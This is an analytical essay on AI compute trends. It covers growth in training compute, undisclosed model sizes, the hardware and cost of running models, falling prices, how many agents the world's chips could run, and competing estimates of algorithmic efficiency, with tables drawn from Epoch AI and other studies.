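Amodei and Hernandez's study made the growth of training compute widely known. They calculated from 15 systems that the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or more than tenfold a year. An addendum the next year gave a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012.

The 3.4-month trend did not last. The largest system in the study was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. If the trend had continued from there, the largest training run of September 2026 would have used about half a million times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

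*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to reconcile these results, using a larger sample of 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before about 2010, and roughly every six months after that for most systems. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, however, a few companies also trained models with about a hundred times more compute than the others, and compute for these largest models grew more slowly. A trend line from ordinary systems in 2012 to the largest models of 2017 is therefore very steep, while one that starts and ends among the largest models is nearly flat.

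The table compares their results with the current ones. Epoch's figure is for language models that were among the five largest when released. Our World in Data, a research publication that presents Epoch's data to a general audience, covers all the models Epoch classes as notable.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All milestone systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
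| Regular-scale systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Notable models (Our World in Data) | 2010–2026 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Some of these rows are less certain than others. The first is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, and its doubling time has an uncertainty range of 17 to 29 months. The large-scale group has 16 systems and a range of about 8 to 17 months. Sevilla and colleagues chose those systems by intuition and then found a statistical rule that fitted the choice, and they say they are not confident in the division. The acceleration after 2010 is much better supported. It appears whether they start the new era in 2010 or 2012, and the Our World in Data figure, which covers a longer period and far more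 models, matches their main trend.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year (90 percent confidence interval). At that rate, it has increased by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

The record has recently risen more slowly than that. GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier, an increase of about threefold a year. This is partly because GPT-4 used far more compute than its contemporaries, so a trend fitted to the top five models also includes the others' growth as they caught up. The largest runs may also be growing more slowly than before, or there may be a larger one for which nobody outside the company has an estimate.

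### More chips, longer runs, better chips

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Researchers could have kept up on a constant budget by replacing their computers from time to time. Growth since then has been too fast for better chips alone to explain, so developers must also have used more chips or run them for longer.

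Going from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of each contribution. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs instead of two, and each was about 1,600 times as fast, on the same assumption about chip type as before. With a utilization of 40 percent, Astra's estimated compute implies a run of about 109 days, or 20 times as long as AlexNet's. The increase is then

50,000 (number of chips) × 1,600 (speed of each) × 20 (length of run) × 1.2 (utilization) ≈ 2 × 10^9.

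On a logarithmic scale, using more chips accounts for about half of this increase, faster chips for a third, and longer training for most of the rest. Part of the speed gain came from using shorter numbers. AlexNet's GPUs worked with 32-bit numbers, while recent chips are fastest with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

Recent growth in training compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth in compute.

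Longer training runs explain some of the extra spending. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold rise in cost by 1.4 leaves a factor of 2.5 for using more hardware at once. On a logarithmic scale, longer training therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the growth. Epoch's own figure for the period since 2018 is about a third. The difference probably comes from the different periods and samples, and it suggests that the split is only approximate.

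Longer runs may not keep adding to the growth in training compute. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and may finish with a better model than one who started earlier. Epoch calculates that, at current rates of progress, a run longer than about nine months isn't worth it. On the current trend, training times would reach that limit around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029.

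Developers could make up for this with more chips, and they already have the hardware for much larger runs. The largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch's estimate. In about 18 days at 40 percent utilization, the whole site could perform as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training required. In nine months, it could perform 15 times as many if its owner used it for nothing else.

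For anyone trying to restrict AI, the cause of the growth in training runs matters as well as its speed. A run that grows by using more chips becomes easier to find because it needs a bigger building and more power. But as chips improve, a run of a fixed size needs fewer of them each year, which makes it harder to find.

### The models with no figure

Our World in Data counts 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database as of December 2026. About half have no estimate of training compute, and many of these are the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's models are among the most capable, but none is in that group. Its training runs may have been smaller, or it may have hidden their size better.

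The missing figures could bias the trend either way. When a company announces a huge cluster, outsiders can use its size to estimate the computing power behind a model, while a company that trained a model with little computing power may see no reason to say so. The known figures would then be too high to represent the frontier as a whole. But a company may also keep an exceptionally large run secret so that competitors can't learn from it, which would make the known figures too low.

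The database's selection criteria also favor large models. A model usually counts as notable because it set a record or because many people used it, and using more compute than anyone else is one of the surest ways to set a record. A program that matched the previous year's best result with a hundredth of the compute might not qualify unless it became popular. The database would therefore show rapid growth in training compute even if the compute needed for every ability were falling quickly.

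Sevilla and colleagues' data on the early decades have the same problem to a lesser degree. Their 19 systems from before 2010 are ones that later researchers remembered and whose authors had described them in enough detail for somebody to count the operations. Many programs from those years must have left no such description. These gaps matter less for the overall picture, because no forgotten program of the 1980s could have used anywhere near as much computation as AlexNet on the computers of the time.

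### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed some of the missing information. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), charts the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, then wrote on the social network X that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

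McCandlish said that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models, and in many cases considerably less. These included some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". He later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main phase, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A figure for pretraining alone could have been much lower than the total.

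A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 25,000 H100s about four months at 40 percent utilization. That is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It is also the threshold for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, which is one reason the claim attracted so much attention.

The claim covers only "most" of the models, so the top ones could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who has published many estimates of this kind, replied that the claim is consistent with a total above 10^26 for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models. He thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5, from the next size down. He considered versions 4.5 to 4.8 of Opus the most likely to fall below 10^26. McCandlish did not name the models, so the ones that "pushed the frontier" may only have led for a few months or on some tasks, and need not include Anthropic's strongest.

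It is also unclear what counts as part of a model's training. Nesov suspects that Anthropic makes some versions by continuing to train an earlier one, in which case a total for the later version might or might not include the compute used to train the earlier one. He also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the outputs of the larger and stronger Mythos 5, a technique called distillation. If so, a developer without Mythos 5 could not have produced Opus 4.8 with the same methods and amount of compute.

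Even with these reservations, the claim is better evidence than an outside estimate, since McCandlish is in a position to know. It also fits what Anthropic told Mollick about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and it provides a rare check on outside estimates. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To fit the new information, he now guesses that it used half as many chips and 16-bit numbers instead of the faster 8-bit ones, which lowers the total about fourfold. An error of that size would matter little in a comparison with the 1980s, but it could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is an outside estimate of the same general kind.

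Kaplan went further than McCandlish, according to Jiqizhixin. He argued that better algorithms now account for most of the improvement in models, so total training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Kaplan made this forecast while his company was arguing about which measures regulators should use.

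Benchmark results also suggest that compute and ability have become somewhat less closely linked. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Anthropic hasn't published Fable's training compute, so outsiders don't know whether it used less than Astra, or how much less. Nesov's comment considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for its predecessor, Fable 5, which would be about a third of Astra's.

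A small final training run doesn't mean that a small organization could have produced the model. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, so that quarter's spending would have paid for around 70 such runs. Much of the money presumably went on serving customers. However, Jiqizhixin reports that Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data all need it.

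A newcomer who had Anthropic's methods and data could skip most of the experiments and would need compute mainly for the final run. One who had to discover the methods independently would need many trial runs first, and none of the databases record how much compute those take.

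## What it takes to run a finished system

XCON took about 2.8 × 10^8 instructions to configure an average order in 1980. Suppose a company gave the same job to a large language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 10,000 tokens, including its reasoning before the answer. At two operations per parameter, the model would need

2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 10^4 tokens = 2 × 10^15 FLOP,

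or about seven million times as much computation as XCON. That is a large ratio, but tiny next to the 50 trillion between XCON's total use up to 1986 and GPT-6 Astra's training run.

The 100 billion is a round figure because companies seldom publish the size of their leading models. Smaller models need much less computation. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Writing 10,000 tokens with it would take 6 × 10^13 FLOP, as much as XCON used for about 200,000 orders.

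A model also has to read its instructions, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. XCON's database listed about eight properties for each of some 420 parts. As text, that might come to 20,000 tokens, and a model that read the whole database for every order would use three times the computation above. The operator could avoid most of this by having the model read the database once and keeping the intermediate results in memory for later orders.

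### What the extra computation buys

The extra computation gives the company a general system. The model that configures the order can also read a customer's request in ordinary English, answer questions about it and write a program to check stock. The company doesn't have to spend months turning experts' knowledge into rules. Someone would still have to give the model DEC's catalog, and probably many of the exceptions that DEC's experts forgot to mention to McDermott, because it can't learn information that was never written down.

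Few companies need so much computation just to configure products. SAP and other makers of business software still sell configurators that use rules and constraints and run on ordinary servers. A constraint is a condition that the finished product must meet, such as a limit on the total power its parts draw. The software searches for a combination of parts that meets every constraint. These configurators cost little to run and give the same answer to the same order every time. If one makes a mistake, an engineer can find the rule that caused it.

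A language model may be more useful for writing and updating the rules than for processing each order. Maintaining the rules was the expensive part of XCON, and a model could do much of that work. The company would then pay for the model's computation only when products changed, and each order would need about as little computation as it did in 1980.

### Why a few chips are enough

Training GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs. A single GPU working at the same rate would have needed about 30,000 years. Running the finished model for one user takes far less computation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could in principle do the 2 × 10^15 FLOP job above in two seconds.

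In practice, memory determines how many chips a large model needs. The chips have to hold all the model's parameters in fast memory because they reread them for each new token. The best evidence about model size comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

*AI Inference Overview*, a set of speed tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists two of the largest models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with 1 trillion. Operators can shrink a model by storing each parameter in about 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. Epoch AI puts the average for models stored this way at 0.54 bytes per parameter, and the memory figures below use that average.

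| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | Hardware that could hold it | Price of chips or card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 860 GB | Eight Nvidia B200s, about 1,500 GB | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 540 GB | Eight H100s, 640 GB | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | 19 GB | One gaming card, 32 GB | Under $2,500 |

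The prices in the first two rows are based on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which states that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The rest of the server would cost extra. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $32 an hour.

A server like this can handle several users at once. SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 255 tokens a second per B200 chip, with each user receiving 75 tokens a second. At that rate, eight chips would serve about 27 users at once. Users can share the chips because the slow step is often fetching parameters from memory, and a chip can use each parameter it fetches for many users' tokens. Someone who runs a copy for private use therefore needs nearly the same hardware as someone with two dozen customers.

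At 75 tokens a second, a 10,000-token answer takes a little over two minutes, about as long as XCON took on its mainframe. The answer uses the equivalent of one chip for 39 seconds, which would cost about five cents if a B200 rented for $5 an hour. In August 1980, XCON took 15 minutes per order on a VAX, which cost about $1.35 at the $130 a day estimated earlier. Machine time for today's far larger computation therefore costs less than XCON's did in 1980.

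Training GPT-6 Astra took about 100,000 GPUs. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured, that many B200s running DeepSeek V4 Pro could serve about 340,000 users at once, or fewer with a larger model or longer texts.

### How soon frontier ability reaches a gaming card

Epoch AI has measured how long the abilities of the best models take to become available on one consumer graphics card. It first worked out the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that costs less than $2,500. The card's 32 GB of memory must hold the model's parameters, about 2 GB of other software, and the KV cache, which stores the results of processing earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to process them again. For a text of 8,000 tokens, this leaves room for about 40 billion parameters.

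Epoch then compared the best open-weight models below that size with the best models of any kind on four measures. The smaller models were behind by:

- 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam
- 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers

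OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent in July 2025.

The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. LM Arena, which relies on users' opinions rather than an exam, gives the longest lag of the four. Epoch also assumed fairly short texts. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the KV cache to about 15 GB and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. But a patient user could run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

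These data end in August 2025, but newer scores from Epoch AI allow a rough check for 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0, and in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. The frontier therefore probably passed 144.9 between those two releases, which would put the small model ten to twelve months behind. The uncertainty ranges of the three scores overlap, and Epoch tested the version Alibaba hosts, which may differ from a copy on a home computer. Still, the check suggests that the lag in early 2026 was at or near the upper end of the earlier range.

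Larger open-weight models were closer to the frontier. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Someone with a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips could therefore run a model about four months behind the frontier, while someone with a gaming card, which costs a hundredth as much, could run one perhaps ten months behind.

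Neither lag measures how soon a person with the same hardware could have trained such a model. A gaming card can run a 35-billion-parameter model because a company trained the model on far better hardware and released it. Some small models were also trained on the outputs of larger ones. If companies stopped training and releasing stronger models, the models a gaming card can run would improve much more slowly, but people would keep those already on their computers.

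### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

People who buy answers from an AI company don't need this hardware, and the price they pay is another measure of what it takes to run a model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

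*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of the falling cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could do it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Costs fell faster for math problems (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold a year).

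The price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for something its competitors can't yet do. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits, and the computation needed falls more slowly than the price. Companies may also sell some answers at a loss to win customers.

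Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold yearly fall in prices. Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth in chip performance per dollar is a factor of 1.49. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a nearly ninefold yearly fall due to other factors, including smaller models, better software for running them and lower profit margins. The training compute needed for a fixed ability has also been falling, but prices are poor evidence of how fast.

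Other studies find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) reports that the price of a given benchmark result has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks list prices from February 2024 to October 2026, adjusts them for each model's ability, speed and other features, and gives more weight to widely used models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) makes a similar adjustment to prices for 3,208 models.

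| Study | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a fixed benchmark score | 13× |
| Thompson | Price of a given benchmark result | 5–10× |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List prices, adjusted for quality and weighted by use | 3.3× |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1× |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None |

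Much of the disagreement probably comes from which prices the studies count. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to get a result, while the two quality-adjusted indexes cover the broader market, including customers who pay more for a familiar model. The lowest price is more relevant to restricting AI, because a violator needs only one cheap way to do something dangerous. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that even the lowest price fell at rates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

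*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also finds that the price of an existing model hardly falls. An unweighted price index of models that stay on sale drops by only 14 percent a year, and the same index weighted by use rises by about 11 percent. Most of the savings come when a new model does the old one's work for less. Halting the training of new models would therefore probably slow the decline in prices a great deal, though chips and the software for running models could still improve.

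### Buying ability at run time

Zhu's price per task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on many tasks their accuracy rises as they write more. Epoch AI found that the average length of their outputs was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, discusses both this trend and the falling price of a fixed level of performance. This year's best results may cost more than last year's best did, even though matching last year's results now costs less.

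Thompson likewise finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more costly models. A developer can therefore raise a benchmark score by spending more on each answer, without training a better model. Someone with a model's parameters but little hardware may not be able to match the developer's published scores.

Agents use even more tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading the results. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and human users for 1.4 trillion, according to Downing (2026), *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed, because an agent refers back to the whole history of the task at each step. The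 KV cache saves most of the repeated computation, but it takes up memory that could otherwise serve more users.

When a developer publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't installed the fix. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. Without human help, it made web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. This cost about $1,000 per version. The model failed to do the same with Chrome.

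At $2 per H100-hour, $1,000 buys 500 hours on one chip, or about two and a half days on a server with eight. This is far more computation than answering one question takes, but the attack needed far less hardware than a frontier training cluster. A criminal group could easily rent such a server.

A team of 1,000 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, each writing 75 tokens a second, would occupy about 300 B200s at the speed SemiAnalysis measured. It would need more chips if the agents had long histories, and fewer if they spent much of their time waiting for tools. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, the 300 chips would draw less than a megawatt, so inspectors who visited only data centers above 100 megawatts would miss them.

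Barnett suggests that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute at run time, it may only be able to do so on large clusters that governments already monitor. That seems plausible for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of agents at once, but it is less reassuring if 1,000 are enough, because governments would then have to find clusters of a few hundred chips. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can do AI research, because running one could quickly produce more efficient training methods, even without another large training run.

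### How many agents the world's chips could run

Hardware limits have a stronger effect on how many copies of a system can run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits chip production. They then calculated how many chips those shipments could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

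The hardware needed to run a finished system depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives a range of 30 million to 170 million agents for frontier models, including 30 million to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. Running day and night, the frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than 30 times the number for Fable 5. Running a copy of one of the strongest closed models may therefore take considerably more hardware than the open-weight examples suggest.

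These estimates assume the hardware does nothing else, and delays in building data centers could keep some of it out of use. They also don't measure how well the agents would work. But they give an idea of how much a government could limit the use of a model by controlling most of the world's chips, even after the model's parameters had leaked. A group with 300 chips could run perhaps 1,000 agents, while the owners of the large data centers could run millions.

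The number of agents that the world's chips can support is growing faster than the chips' raw speed. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while total speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) argues for counting memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Newer chips have improved in both, which helps agents because they need to keep so much text in memory. A rule that counted only FLOP/s would therefore miss part of the growth in how many agents a given stock of chips can run.

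*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be rising much faster than the capacity to produce them. So far, cheaper answers have not left AI companies with idle chips, because customers have found uses for many more tokens.

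## What efficiency studies show about the compute needed for a fixed ability

Developers use more compute each year to train their best models, but matching an older model takes less each year. A company that learns to train a given model with a third of the operations usually keeps using all its chips and trains a better model. Anyone satisfied with the old model can now train it with a third of the compute.

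Suppose the largest training run of some year takes 10^25 FLOP, and frontier compute keeps growing at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year. If better methods and data also cut the compute for a fixed ability to a third each year, then two years later:

- the largest run takes 10^25 × 5 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP
- matching the original model takes 10^25 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a fixed ability each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Barnett quotes a range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, matching the ability of the 10^25 FLOP model two years later would cost about $1.5 million at the low end of that range and about $4,000 at the high end.

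### Fitting a formula to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that people quote most often, a roughly threefold fall each year. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date and the loss, or prediction error, on standard test passages. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

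L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Ho and his co-authors then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a parameter or token in a 2020 model counts for more than one in a 2015 model. If newer models predict better than expected from their size and data, the researchers attribute the difference to better methods.

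They tried about 90 versions of this formula and checked how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as twofold to sixfold.

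The figure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other later training. It does include gains from better training text, because the formula can't separate the effect of a cleaner dataset from that of an algorithm that learns more from the same data.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a saving of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues never saw a saving that large between two actual models. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) cites a critic's argument that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated, and admits that the argument is "potentially quite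 devastating".

Several other estimates are nevertheless similar. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared the length of the tasks that models in two open-weight families can complete and estimated that efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that prices for open-weight models of fixed ability fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, though this measures the compute needed to run models rather than train them. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

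*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much compute, release date and developer each contributed to a model's score on the MMLU-Pro exam. Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

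### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks test abilities more directly than loss does, but they usually become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Each model gets a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating. The gap between the two predicts the score, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts who will win. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

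To convert capability into compute, the researchers had to know how much capability extra compute buys when nothing else changes. Meta had trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods and data. Averaged over three generations, multiplying the compute by e (about 2.72) raised a model's capability by 0.168 points. Better methods raised the capability of frontier models by a further 0.297 points a year at a given amount of compute. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply it by

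e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6,

so the compute for a fixed ability fell about sixfold a year.

This number depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. It is fourfold a year using only the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using only Llama 3.1. With the statistical uncertainty in each estimate, the range is from no progress to 50-fold.

As a check, the team also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. In each of ten narrow bands of capability, they found the first model and then each later model that had used less compute than any before it. The compute needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, depending on the band, with a median of about tenfold. They trust this method less because a single pair of models can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Counting that difference as a month's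 progress would imply a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

### Why some estimates reach 60-fold

The highest estimate in Barnett's range relies mainly on this matching method. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold, with individual levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold.

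Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, or how fast others can reproduce an ability once somebody has it. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and may have the leader's published methods or a stronger model to learn from.

In an online discussion of the essay, a critic objected that some starting models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result. Inefficient starting models can still distort such comparisons, though. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, reached the same level on the index as Grok 4 had 12 weeks earlier, with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/130 of the estimate for Grok 4. This gap mostly shows how much more compute xAI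 used than the ability needed. Scher excludes Grok 4 from the main results because its compute estimate is too uncertain.

Other features of the method also raise the rate. The scores benefit from post-training (all the training after pretraining), but the compute figures mostly leave it out. Scher thinks post-training was under 10 percent of the total for most of these models. Reasoning models were tested at their highest setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from extra computation at run time. Developers of newer models are also more likely to have tuned them for these benchmarks.

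After considering other studies, Scher estimates that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold. The critic forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in the next year, and Scher forecast about 20-fold, a much smaller disagreement than they had about the method.

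Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80 percent range of two to 50. This is higher than his 2024 estimate because it counts post-training. An earlier analysis had found that, on some benchmarks, post-training improved the first reasoning models as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have.

Ho also thinks that better data may account for most of the progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks the developers care about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Model designs haven't changed enough to explain such rapid progress on their own. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and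 works in a broadly similar way.

### Testing innovations one at a time

Comparing published models can't show which changes produced the savings. To investigate this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which sets how far each weight is adjusted, and the method for encoding each word's position in the text.

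Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gives a prediction that a model with every improvement needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. The actual saving was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for changes the team couldn't test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

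The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens with scale. The smaller changes since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

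Another gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute better between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with larger budgets to spend most of the increase on bigger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that parameters and data should instead grow in equal proportion. Developers who followed the earlier advice wasted little compute on small models but more on large ones.

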